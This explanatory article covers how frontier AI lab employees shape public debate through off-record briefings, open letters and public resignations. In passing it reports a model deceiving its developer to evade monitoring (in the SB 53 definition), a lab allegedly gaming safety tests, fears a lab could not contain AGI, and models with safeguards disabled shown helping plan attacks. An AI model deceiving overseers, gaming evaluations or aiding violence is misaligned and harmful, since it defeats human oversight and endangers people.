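# How staff of frontier AI companies influence public debate outside formal channels

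## What lab staff know, and what makes a channel informal

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the usual examples. People who work there learn things about these systems well before outsiders do, and some share what they know or fear through channels that nobody designed for that purpose. They talk privately to reporters and legislators, sign open letters, or resign and publish their reasons.

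Which models are "most capable" changes with every release, so lawmakers have used a measurable threshold instead. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on transparency in AI development, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the text. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. A *large* frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue. A company could meet both thresholds with a model well behind the best, and the law requires a yearly review of its definitions to address problems like this. The everyday, relative sense of "frontier" is more useful here.

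### What staff see first

Most obviously, lab staff know about the next model before the public does. OpenAI reported that it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before it released GPT-4, so for half a year some of its employees were working with a system the public had not seen. Other models may never be released. An interview study, *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), asked researchers what labs would do with models capable of AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected the labs to keep such models in-house and only a fifth expected a public release. The sample is small and the answers are guesses, though informed ones. Interviewees also listed pressures against keeping models in-house, including insiders leaking milestones.

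A model in internal use can differ a good deal from the one customers get. Kwon and Casper write in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) that companies often run "helpful-only" versions for research, which comply with any request, and may let internal systems change experimental code or launch training runs. Users, academics, journalists and rivals all find out what a product does once it is on sale, but they have no access to internal systems and can't tell how thoroughly a company tests them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the subject, suggests that labs may find faults in these systems only after something fails, though its analysis is openly speculative because outsiders have so little information.

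Lab staff also see all of their company's safety incidents, including those it doesn't have to report. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but it defines the term narrowly. The definition covers deaths and injuries after the theft of a model or a loss of control over one, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. It excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, as well as most near misses. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public gets only an anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027.

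Internal disagreements are even harder to see from outside, because no procedure calls for disclosing them. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (September 2026) described a debate inside OpenAI over how far and how fast the AI race could safely go. A legislator cannot tell from a lab's published safety report whether the people who ran the tests agreed with the conclusion.

Outsiders seek out lab employees because they know things their companies haven't made public. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that most of what is known about developers' practices is what developers chose or were required to disclose; disclosure by employees is the exception. In June 2024, thirteen current and former lab employees wrote in the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that companies hold "substantial non-public information"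 about their systems' capabilities and the adequacy of their safeguards, with weak duties to share it with governments and none to share it with civil society. Those duties have since grown. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. But the company writes the summary, the state keeps it confidential, and Kwon and Casper found no mechanism for checking it independently.

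An insider's account is also limited, because one engineer sees only one part of a large company and hears about the rest second-hand. When the 2024 letter appeared, the newsletter Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the only specific complaint the letter's organiser, Daniel Kokotajlo, made in the accompanying New York Times article was that "some employees believed" Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied it.

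### Formal routes, informal channels and five questions

A formal route is a procedure that a company or a law sets up to receive concerns. A company hotline is one, and so is a board committee that takes complaints from staff, or a regulator's reporting office. An informal channel is a way for staff to reach outsiders that neither a law nor a company procedure sets up to receive concerns. Three informal channels matter most in practice:

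- An off-record briefing is a private conversation in which an insider informs an outsider on condition of not being named. Stricter terms may also bar publication.
- An open letter is a published text with a demand or warning that many people sign, some of them perhaps anonymously.
- A public departure is a resignation with a public statement of concern about the employer or the industry.

"Informal" describes the route a statement takes, not whether using that route is lawful or wise. It is also distinct from "leak", which means a disclosure of confidential company information that the company did not authorise. An off-record briefing may contain a leak or only opinion, and a resignation letter can contain a leak just as a phone call can.

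Most cases can be classified by asking whether the speaker gives their name, whether they act alone or in a group, whether they still work for the company, whether the company authorised the message, and whether the message contains confidential facts or only an opinion. The typical answers are below, with a hotline for comparison.

| Channel | Gives a name? | Alone or in a group? | Still employed? | Authorised? | Confidential facts? |
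|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-record briefing | To the listener only | Usually alone | Often | No | Sometimes |
| Open letter | Some signers do | Group | Mixed | No | Seldom |
| Public departure | Yes | Usually alone | Leaving | No | Seldom |
| Company hotline (formal) | Optional | Usually alone | Usually | Yes | Often |

William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who signed the 2024 letter, distinguishes risk-related concerns, trade secrets and confidential information in his essay *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. He treats a risk-related concern as an argument that a system causes harm or could. Trade secrets are details that would let a competitor copy the technology. Confidential information is a much larger category that covers everything non-public, including trade secrets but also internal discussions and safety measures that give no competitive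 advantage. Much of what outsiders most want to know is confidential but of little use to a rival.

The answers also conflict. Someone who gives only opinions is less likely to break a confidentiality agreement but has less to offer. Platformer thought the 2024 letter lacked detail and suggested that its signers' agreements with their employers might be one reason. Similarly, all four signers who then worked at OpenAI withheld their names, which protected them but left readers unable to judge what they were in a position to know.

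### Exit, voice and loyalty

Social scientists' standard terms for what discontented members of an organisation do come from a 1970 book by the economist Albert Hirschman. A customer or member who sees an organisation getting worse can leave, which is exit, or stay and try to change it by complaint or pressure, which is voice. Loyalty is the attachment that makes leaving harder, which gives voice some time to work. Hirschman wanted to know how failing organisations recover, and he treated exit and voice as the two ways managers find out that something is wrong.

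Hirschman later decided that he had underrated voice. In an article with the same title as his book, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman (1980) argued that people who normally find protest a chore may find it rewarding when the public interest is at stake. Customers stop buying a food product that tastes worse, but they complain about one that endangers health. He added that voice is most useful when the producer does not yet know how to supply what people want, because complaints provide detail that silent departures don't. Both points apply rather well to frontier labs. The concern is public safety, and the producers admit they don't yet know how to ensure it. "We do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence," said a man quoted in the same September Axios article, meaning a way to make AI far beyond human ability reliably do what its makers intend. Hirschman also observed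 that when customers drift between equally unsatisfactory suppliers, each supplier gains as many as it loses and learns nothing. Researchers who move quietly from one lab to another may have about as little effect.

In this scheme, an off-record briefing is voice from somebody who stays. An open letter is collective voice, though some of its signers may have left long before. A public departure is both exit and voice, so it fits the scheme less well, because the scheme presents the two as alternatives. Exit can also happen without voice. Public Books' *Listen Closely*, an essay for the book's fiftieth anniversary, gives the example of James Mattis, who resigned as US defence secretary in late 2018 and refrained from publicly criticising the president until June 2020. But when a researcher quits and publishes the reasons, the resignation is part of the message, because giving up a salary and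 perhaps valuable shares shows that the researcher means it.

Staff can also influence a company by threatening to leave, without actually leaving. When OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, the vast majority of employees threatened to quit unless he came back. He was back within five days. Hirschman's complainants address management, whereas lab staff who use an informal channel address outsiders, who may or may not then put pressure on management. Staff can also be loyal to something other than their employer. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) quotes an anonymous Google DeepMind researcher who criticised the company's 2026 Pentagon contract and spoke of a long-standing pride in "doing AI for good". Loyalty of that kind can keep people in their jobs while setting them against their managers.

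Google's staff had combined exit and voice eight years earlier. In September 2017 Google signed an 18-month contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Workers leaked information about the project to the media, according to a summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, and the press revealed the contract in March 2018. About 3,000 employees signed a letter of protest in April, and by June Fortune (2018) put the number above 4,000. They wrote, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war," and asked for a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*, 2018).

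About a dozen people resigned. One told Gizmodo (2018) that they were "less and less impressed" with how the company treated people's concerns. This fits Hirschman's account of exit after voice has failed. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told her staff that there would be no follow-on contract. Google conceded less than is often believed. It kept working on Maven until March 2019, and The Intercept (2018) reported that it had not committed to turning down other military AI contracts.

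### Three invented cases

Suppose an engineer at a lab writes on her personal social media account, under her own name, that her employer is moving too fast. The channel is informal because no one set up her account to receive concerns. A company policy that tolerates personal posts would not make it formal, because such a policy doesn't create a procedure for listening to them. Her post also fits none of the three main kinds of informal channel, since she is alone, still employed and speaking without authorisation, and she offers only an opinion. It would become a leak if she added that a model failed a particular unpublished test last week. Posts like hers are fairly common. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* reported that Hieu Pham, then at OpenAI, posted in February 2026 that he finally felt "the existential threat that AI is posing".

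If a lab's policy team meets legislators behind closed doors, on company orders, to explain why a bill would do damage, that is lobbying, not an informal channel in the sense used here. This holds even if the meeting is off the record and the team shares confidential figures, because the fourth question is whether the company authorised the communication, and here it did. Sharing the figures isn't a leak either, since the company chose to release them. But if one member of the team stays behind and tells an aide, on condition of not being named, that the safety researchers disagree with what the aide has just heard, that conversation is an off-record briefing. The aide may have trouble telling the two apart, and so may a newspaper's readers when a story cites "a person familiar with the matter".

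The third case is less clear. A researcher has dinner with a friend who works at a university and talks through some odd results from tests of an unreleased model. She wants technical advice and isn't trying to influence anyone. If the results are confidential and nobody cleared the conversation, it is still a leak, because the definition requires neither a particular motive nor publication. Whether it is also an off-record briefing depends on whether she set terms about naming her, which friends often don't do. If the friend instead works for a third-party evaluator, an independent organisation that the lab has allowed to examine this model, the conversation may be part of the job. If the lab has already published the results, discussing them isn't a leak.

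### From 2018 to 2026

More staff protests followed Maven at Google in 2018. In August staff learned of Dragonfly, a secret project for a censored Chinese search engine, and wrote another open letter. Two anonymous employees complained of "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole", according to Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020). In November 20,000 employees and contractors walked out over sexual harassment. Staff had power partly because AI talent was hard to replace, a point that *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) takes up from Belfield. A former employee told Nolan that Google then shut down many of the internal mailing lists and the internal social network on which staff had organised, which may have given them another reason to take grievances outside the company. The 2024 letter moved the argument from military contracts to the dangers of the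 technology itself and the right to talk about them. Staff raised both subjects in 2026. Around a thousand people signed a letter against Google's new Pentagon contract, but management did not give way. In September Jacob Coxon resigned publicly from Anthropic, and two current employees there publicly confirmed some of what he said, according to Fortune (2026). By late November the AI critic Gary Marcus was passing on an Axios report about dozens of employees, under the headline *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking* (2026).

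## Off-record briefings to journalists, officials and non-profit groups

Before an insider tells a reporter anything of substance, the two normally agree on what the reporter may publish and how to describe the source. Journalists have four standard terms for these agreements, and people at policy meetings often use a fifth, the Chatham House Rule. An off-record briefing can take place under any of these terms except "on the record", and "off the record" is the strictest of them.

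### What each term allows

Suppose a safety tester at an AI lab says that her company cut the testing of a new model from eight weeks to two.

| Terms | What the listener may do | What could appear in print |
|---|---|---|
| On the record | Quote her by name | "We needed eight weeks and got two," said Maria Lopez, who tests models at the company. |
| On background | Publish the information with an agreed description of her | The company cut testing from eight weeks to two, according to a person who worked on the tests. |
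| Deep background | Publish the information without any source | It is understood that the company cut testing from eight weeks to two. |
| Off the record | Publish nothing she said | Nothing, unless someone else confirms it. |
| Chatham House Rule | Use what people said at a meeting, but identify no participant and no participant's employer | A speaker at a recent meeting said that one AI company had cut testing from eight weeks to two. |

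The table defines the four journalistic terms as the Associated Press (AP), a news agency, does in the News Literacy Project's *Evaluating unnamed sources in news reports*, but not everyone uses these definitions. Under AP's definition, a reporter who hears something off the record may try to verify it elsewhere. The US State Department's ground rules for interviews with officials forbid any use of off-the-record information in the story and allow it only for "the education of the reporter". Reporters sometimes follow up such information with other sources anyway, according to Oxford University Press' *Levels of attribution*, and some people say "off the record" when they mean "on background". An archived copy of the State Department's rules contradicts itself on deep background, first allowing the reporter to use the information "to help present the story" and then forbidding any use of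 it in the story. The office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) has nearly the same text without the contradiction.

An engineer who has never dealt with the press could easily say "off the record", expecting silence, and find the reporter calling her colleagues the next morning. The Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *Best Practices* advises reporters to explain the terms in ordinary words instead of jargon, including exactly how they will describe the source in print. It also warns them not to promise that nobody else will learn the source's name, because most newsrooms require them to tell an editor.

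The Chatham House Rule, which the London policy institute Chatham House wrote for meetings, allows participants to use what they hear but forbids them to reveal the identity or affiliation of the speakers or anyone else present. The ban on revealing affiliation matters in AI because there are so few frontier labs that a sentence naming one may well reveal where the speaker works. When the rule isn't strict enough, Chatham House holds the event off the record.

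All five terms govern publication, but many of the people lab staff brief don't publish anything. A legislative aide can honour a promise of complete secrecy and still act on what she heard, by asking a company's witness a pointed question at a hearing or changing a clause in a draft bill. An insider who wants to limit how the information is used in these ways has to ask for that limit separately.

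### Leaks, plants and pleaks

An unnamed source may have their employer's approval to speak. A writer in the Star Tribune complained about government officials who insist on anonymity even when they have their bosses' full approval. In *The Leaky Leviathan*, the legal scholar David Pozen (2013) used government records and about two dozen interviews to develop a theory of how the US executive branch handles disclosures about national security. He sorted the disclosures by whether anyone had authorised them.

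A plant is an authorised disclosure that advances the administration's aims. One White House official told Pozen that for every significant national security announcement "there is a structured layout of how we will do the leaking". A leak in the strict sense is unauthorised. Pozen thinks most cases fall between the two and calls them "pleaks". For example, an agency may let a senior official talk to a reporter about a subject without vetting what she says.

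Pozen places a disclosure on this scale using three tests. He asks how close the speaker is to the president, in rank and in daily work, and how well the disclosure matches what the president wants. He also asks whether a president who wanted the fact made public would approve of this person releasing it in this way. Chelsea Manning, who gave WikiLeaks some 250,000 diplomatic cables, scores near zero on all three.

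The test works for a lab if the chief executive is substituted for the president. A chief scientist who tells a reporter over lunch that the next model is astonishing scores high on every part of it, even if nobody approved the remark. A contractor who passes on a safety memo that management had shelved scores low. A head of safety who privately tells a legislator that her team can't get enough computing power is harder to score. She is close to the chief executive and her job may include talking to officials, but he would probably prefer that she hadn't mentioned it. If the company finds out and does nothing, it has tolerated the disclosure without authorising it.

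Pozen explains this tolerance by saying that "plants need to be watered with leaks". If the government punished every real leak, readers would soon work out that any anonymous story that went unpunished had official backing. Sagar (2013), in a reply to Pozen, wrote that this discovery would greatly limit the usefulness of planting. Officials who want to plant stories therefore have a reason to tolerate leaks. Pozen counted roughly a dozen prosecutions for leaks to the media in the 96 years after the Espionage Act of 1917.

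Pozen thought some of his arguments might apply to other institutions but did not test this. A company probably has less need to plant stories than a government does. The White House plants stories about drone strikes partly because it can't officially acknowledge the strikes, while a lab can announce good news openly. Still, a lab may want to float a release date or give its side of a dispute with a regulator without being named.

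His other findings seem more likely to apply to AI labs. Leading journalists told him that they often did not know what authorisation their sources had, and could not realistically find out. He also drew on a list of motives by Stephen Hess, a scholar of relations between government and the press. People leak out of vanity, to win a reporter's goodwill, to help or hurt a policy, to settle a grudge, to test a reaction, or to expose an abuse. Hess associated only the last with career staff. By most accounts, senior officials leak far more than junior ones. If labs are similar, the "person familiar with the matter" will be an executive more often than readers suppose.

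### From a private claim to a published one

AP's rules are a fair guide to how a careful newsroom handles unnamed sources. According to *When is it OK to use anonymous sources*, the material must be information rather than opinion or speculation, vital to the story, and unobtainable on other terms. The source must be in a position to know, and a manager must approve the material's use. AP also routinely seeks more than one independent source, and it expects reporters to describe the source as specifically as they can, including the source's motive where relevant.

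In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety evaluations of its flagship models from months to days, citing eight people familiar with the testing, including one who had tested its o3 model. Testers said that evaluators had once found dangerous capabilities only two months into a six-month testing period, and that some tests covered earlier versions of a model and not the one OpenAI released. METR, a third-party evaluator that worked with OpenAI, corroborated the account, according to *Anonymous Sources*, a set of case studies by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports insiders who want to raise concerns. METR's support adds considerable weight because METR is named and has its own experience of the testing. The number of sources is harder to assess, because readers cannot tell whether all eight saw the same schedule, in which case they amount to one piece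 of evidence about it.

A document can make a story depend much less on the source's credibility. In August 2025 Reuters reported on a 200-page Meta policy that allowed the company's chatbots to engage children in "sensual" conversation. An anonymous employee was behind the story, but once Meta had confirmed that the document existed and revised it, the employee's identity and motives hardly mattered. Leaked copies of OpenAI's exit agreements had the same effect in 2024. Documents can still mislead, because the leaker chooses which ones to hand over.

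Reporters then ask the company to comment. A confirmation like Meta's is the most useful reply for readers, who must choose between two accounts if the company denies the story and learn almost nothing if it stays silent. Pozen describes how a reporter with one scrap of a story may tell the White House that it will run regardless, and officials then cooperate to add context and limit the damage. The finished article mixes leaked and planted information, and readers can't tell which is which. A lab's press office could presumably do the same.

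Readers still depend on the reporter, because with unnamed sources there is "no outside way to verify what the journalist has written", according to the News Literacy Project. It suggests checking how precisely the article describes the source and whether it explains the need for anonymity. The Ethics and Journalism Initiative gives "a person who read the board meeting minutes and saw the filing" as an example of a precise description, while "a person familiar with the matter" could be an executive, her lawyer or an investor. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey, 68% of Americans said that an anonymous source had at least some influence on whether they found a story credible.

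### AIWI's thirty cases

AIWI tracked 30 selected anonymous disclosures between March 2025 and February 2026 and classed 16 of them as being about AI safety. It says anonymous disclosures in those 12 months outnumbered all the named cases it had documented over nearly a decade.

AIWI calls its cases "selected" but gives no rule for the selection. Of the sixteen it describes, seven concern OpenAI, six xAI, two Meta, one Anthropic and none Google. Google's absence might mean that its staff have fewer worries, keep them to themselves, or talk to reporters whose stories AIWI did not pick, but the list doesn't show which.

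Some of the insiders never worked at a lab. An account of federal officials using xAI's chatbot Grok to monitor civil servants came from people who knew about the government's side. A story about xAI's Pentagon contract relied on a former Pentagon contracting official. When OpenAI sent subpoenas to non-profit critics, the best-known insider to object was Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, who did so publicly under his own name. The stories also cover a wide range of subjects, including delays to OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project, which are only loosely related to safety.

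This sample can't show how often lab staff talk, whether they talk more than they used to, or how many of their claims are true. It includes only cases that reached the press, so it misses conversations that produced no story, claims that an editor rejected, and warnings that went only to a legislator. The share of 16 in 30 therefore describes the cases AIWI chose. The comparison with named cases has a similar weakness unless AIWI looked for both kinds of case in the same way.

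AIWI also lists consequences, noting that French police raided xAI's offices days after the Washington Post published former employees' accounts of how the company had handled sexual content. The timing doesn't establish that the article caused the raid.

The sourcing varies widely across the list. One story relied on a single person, while another drew on more than 30 current and former xAI workers who reviewed data for Grok and described requests for child sexual abuse material. Each counts as one case, but the second story deserves more confidence.

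### The Gladstone report

The best-documented case of lab staff confiding in people who worked for a government involved Gladstone AI, a four-person company that the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris set up to brief American officials on AI. Jeremie Harris, its chief executive, said in GZERO's *Avoiding extinction* that "friends at the frontier labs, including OpenAI itself" had helped convince the brothers that AI was about to advance very quickly. They briefed everyone from cabinet secretaries to working-level staff, and found a team at the State Department that already took the subject seriously.

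The department commissioned a study, and work started in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, according to VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines*. Krietzberg, in *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report*, put the contract's value at $250,000. Harris, Harris and Beall published the resulting report, *Defense in Depth*, on 11 March 2024. They called for interim safeguards, a new agency with power to license advanced AI, and controls on the supply chain for AI chips. The cover page carried a disclaimer that the views were theirs and not the department's.

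Harris and colleagues spent thirteen months talking to more than 200 people, including people at the labs, American, British and Canadian officials, cloud providers, safety organisations and security experts. Their summary gives no breakdown, and accounts of the report often mistakenly treat the total as a measure of opinion inside the labs. Harris and colleagues described their lab sources as "formal and informal contacts", so some presumably spoke with their employer's knowledge and others without it.

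News coverage focused on the informal contacts. Perrigo (2024), in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says*, described several of their worries for TIME. One person spoke of a "lax approach to safety" at a lab that did not want to slow down. Another feared that their lab could not contain the artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most tasks at least as well as a person) that it expected to build soon. Many technical staff privately thought their lab's security was too weak to stop a sophisticated attacker from stealing its models. Someone with "direct knowledge" of one lab believed it was gaming its safety tests by tuning models to pass questions it knew in advance. Egan, in *AI could pose 'extinction-level' threat to humans and the US must intervene*, quoted an employee who thought openly releasing one particular next-generation model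 would be "horribly bad".

Harris and colleagues withheld the speakers' names and employers. Jeremie Harris told TIME that his company had become "a de-facto clearing house for the concerns of frontier researchers". He said many of these people had considered speaking out but decided that they would probably lose their influence over later decisions if they did. In Hirschman's terms, they chose voice without exit, and they used an intermediary so that they could keep raising concerns. Perrigo's article included a note inviting lab employees with similar concerns to contact him on an encrypted messaging app.

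In a small private poll, Gladstone also asked technical staff at frontier labs how likely it was that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" during 2024. Their answers ranged from 4% to 20%. Egan noted that the report warned these estimates were informal and probably subject to significant bias. Krietzberg found a post in which one of the Harrises said they had asked only "5-10" people. This Harris called the 20% figure slightly anomalous, but added that those who worked on the most advanced systems had given higher numbers in every case.

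With so few respondents, each end of the range may be one person's guess. The question was also vague, since "global and irreversible" could cover anything from human extinction to a leaked model that nobody can take back. No such catastrophe happened in 2024, but that is only weak evidence that the estimates were too high. Even if the true chance had been 20%, there would have been an 80% chance of avoiding one.

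Krietzberg also criticized the report's evidence. Harris and colleagues said there was support for the idea that advanced systems might seek power, but did not explore that support. They acknowledged that no direct empirical evidence showed a future AGI would be dangerous, and that labs might have reasons to exaggerate how close they were to building one. Mark Beall, the third author, left Gladstone on publication day to launch a political fundraising group on AI safety, which made the report look less impartial. David Bader, a data scientist whom Krietzberg interviewed, saw "a lot of hype" but thought the policy proposals were sensible.

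A more basic problem is that Gladstone passed on the worries without naming the people who raised them or their companies, so no company could answer them. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic did not immediately respond to TIME. Harris and colleagues, who were arguing for strict regulation, also chose which remarks to quote. Some of the claims are easier to check than others, however. Government inspectors could look for weak security, but the poll contained nothing they could inspect.

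### Briefings that companies authorise

Labs also brief officials more openly. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gave separate classified briefings to House Homeland Security Committee staff about their new models' hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. At the time, Anthropic was withholding Mythos Preview from public release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and OpenAI was releasing GPT-5.4-Cyber in stages. The briefings also touched on a memo in which the White House accused China of copying American models on an industrial scale.

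Both companies talked freely about the meetings. OpenAI said it had held several with House and Senate committees that week and one with the White House, and Anthropic described its own as part of "ongoing engagement". The meetings were secret, but they were not off-record briefings, because the companies had authorised them. Axios heard about them from a committee aide, whom it did not name.

A company that sends its own staff can bring classified material and technical experts, and it can be held to what they say. A worried engineer who meets an aide for coffee can offer none of this. But the company picks the subject, and it can use a briefing about what foreign hackers might do with its model to argue that the company should be trusted. If its safety team wanted another month, nobody present has a reason to mention it. The think tank CNAS (2025) warned that technical expertise remained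 concentrated in a handful of companies, and that the information they voluntarily shared with the federal government would probably not be enough as they had more to lose from openness.

### Listeners who say it moved them

Few people have said publicly that such conversations changed their minds, and the clearest example comes from a journalist. In March 2025 the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein opened a podcast episode called *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming* by saying that person after person, from AI labs and from government, had been telling him that AGI was about to arrive. He took them seriously enough to urge sceptical listeners to reconsider. His guest, Ben Buchanan, who had been President Biden's special adviser on AI, spoke under his own name, but the people from the labs remained anonymous.

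In *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, Marcus agreed that AGI would matter enormously but thought Klein was far too sure that it was imminent. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* cites Klein's piece and argues more broadly that talk of AGI "adds a veneer of inevitability" to debates about AI and gives governments an excuse to neglect the effects of existing systems. On this view, Klein's visitors were helping their employers whether they meant to or not.

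Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has imagined one of these visits from the point of view of a policymaker in 2025. In his account, "some relatively young person with a PhD and an earnest yet worried demeanor" says that something like a god is two years away and that everyone will die unless the government acts. An official with no technical staff has little except the visitor's manner by which to judge such a claim.

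Non-profit researchers also hear such things and sometimes pass them on. Daniel Kokotajlo, who organised the 2024 open letter and now works outside the labs, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that security experts at major labs say to him, "Of course we're probably penetrated by the CCP already", meaning the Chinese Communist Party. This closely resembles what Gladstone heard about lab security. The two accounts may not be independent, however, because few people know about security at frontier labs and some of them may have spoken to both Kokotajlo and Gladstone.

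A few officials have described on the record how a private demonstration affected them. In April 2026, members of the House Homeland Security Committee watched someone use AI models with their safeguards disabled to show how the models could help with a school shooting or a bombing. Representative August Pfluger called it "very scary" and told reporters that guardrails were needed. Axios did not report that lab employees had given this briefing. Pfluger saw the demonstration himself, so he is in a stronger position than someone who has only an insider's word.

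### Whose interests an unnamed source serves

Critics point out that anonymous sourcing lets people pursue private disputes in public, and this happens at labs. A March 2025 Wall Street Journal account, which AIWI includes among its cases, described how, before the board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, OpenAI executives had collected screenshots to support allegations that he had misled people. Anyone who described those events had probably taken a side. A source can also serve the company as a whole. An employee who says in confidence that the next model is frighteningly powerful may be sincere, but the claim may also appeal to investors.

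The usual defence of anonymous sourcing is that reporters who insisted on names would hear very little. Pozen reluctantly relied on anonymous officials for a study of anonymous officials because, on the record, "few were willing to discuss anything interesting". The News Literacy Project quotes a New York Times editor on government sources: "It's almost impossible to get people who know anything to talk." Lab employees also have good reason to be careful. In February 2026 The Information, citing one unnamed person, reported that OpenAI's security staff had built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, emails and documents, and fed it news articles to help work out which employees had had access to the leaked information.

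The reply is convincing for facts but much less so for forecasts. The Meta policy would very likely have stayed secret if Reuters had insisted on naming its source, and once Meta had confirmed it, the source's motives no longer mattered. But no document can confirm that AGI is two years away, so readers have to judge that forecast by who is making it and what they stand to gain, and anonymity hides both. AP's ban on anonymous opinion and speculation would have kept Gladstone's poll out of an AP story, along with most of what Klein heard from his visitors. Columnists and government contractors don't work under that rule, so their readers would do well to disregard anonymous opinion and speculation themselves.

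Hunting for leakers may also backfire. If Pozen is right about how audiences reason, readers would assume that management had approved any anonymous stories that still appeared after a lab had caught every unauthorised source.

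## Open letters signed by lab employees

An open letter lists and counts its signers, so it gives readers some idea of who is behind a warning and how many colleagues agree, which an anonymous warning from inside a lab does not. But all the signers have to accept the same wording, so organisers who want many signatures usually have to make weaker demands.

Lab employees have signed three prominent open letters since 2024. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2024 with thirteen signers, asked AI companies to let staff speak about risks. In February 2026, Google and OpenAI employees signed *We Will Not Be Divided*, which urged their leaders to refuse two military uses of AI. More than a thousand employees of rival labs signed *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, which asked the US government to help create the means to slow AI research.

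### Gathering and checking the names

The group behind the 2024 Right to Warn letter formed after Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and revealed that he had refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. Eight of the letter's thirteen signers had already left their labs.

Outsiders played a larger part in the two letters of 2026. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported that the organisers of the February letter did not work for Google or OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the July letter. An outside group can approach staff at several rival companies at once, and the labs cannot fire its members. But it also has its own aims,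 and the people who sign its text may not have chosen the subject.

Most signers of the February letter added their names after it was published. Lee (2026) counted 223 signers on Friday 27 February, 176 from Google and 47 from OpenAI. The New American's *Tech Workers Push Back Against DOD Demands for AI* reported 787 by the morning of Monday 2 March, 691 from Google and 96 from OpenAI. Fortune (2026) put the total at nearly 900 on 10 March.

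The July letter had 1,134 signatures on the day it came out, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* reported 1,293 on the morning of 30 July, and the programmer Simon Willison gave 1,324 on his weblog by 2 August. In September Fortune still wrote "more than 1,300". The July total therefore grew by about a sixth in five days and then hardly at all, while the February total roughly quadrupled within two weeks of the first reports. The July organisers had probably lined up most of their signers in advance.

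The organisers of the February letter verified that signers worked where they claimed to. Lee wrote that former employees could also sign, while Engadget described all the signers as current staff. Signers could hide their names from the public, and about half had done so when the total stood at just over 450, sometime between 27 February and 2 March.

Verifying anonymous signers means that somebody knows who they are. An organiser might send a link to the signer's work email address, which is quick but leaves a trace on the employer's server. Asking for a photograph of a staff badge avoids that but leaves the organiser with a file that could identify the signer. Either way, much as with a reporter's source, one person or a small group knows the signer's name, and everybody else has to trust them.

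Organisers also decide how signatories are listed. An OpenAI employee who posts online as "roon" wrote that he had signed the July letter under his real name, but that the organisers "decided it's cooler if I'm roon". The letter's website listed chief scientists and co-founders first and nearly all of the anonymous signers last, so a journalist who copied only the first dozen names would have a list of very senior people.

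akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a plain-text copy of the website's list, recorded 867 named and 267 anonymous signers on 28 July. That is 24% anonymous, against 6 of the 13 signers in 2024 and about half in February. People presumably saw less need to hide when their own executives had signed. Even so, dozens of Anthropic employees stayed anonymous on a letter that their chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed by name. Some may have worried more about strangers online than about their employer.

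### What each group asked for

| | A Right to Warn | We Will Not Be Divided | Pacing the Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 4 June 2024 | Late February 2026 | 28 July 2026 |
| Addressed to | AI companies | The leaders of Google and OpenAI | The US government |
| Request | Four commitments to protect staff who speak about risks | Keep refusing to let the military use AI for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight | Support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI research |
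| Signatures | 13 on 4 June 2024 | 223 on 27 February, 787 on 2 March and nearly 900 on 10 March 2026 | 1,134 on 28 July, 1,293 on 30 July and 1,324 by 2 August 2026 |
| Most senior signers | Researchers | Rank-and-file staff, about half of them anonymous | Chief executives, co-founders and chief scientists |

The 2024 signers asked companies to commit to four principles. A company would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish critics by withholding money or shares they had already earned. It would set up an anonymous process for staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body with relevant expertise. It would also let staff raise such concerns in public, as long as they protected trade secrets.

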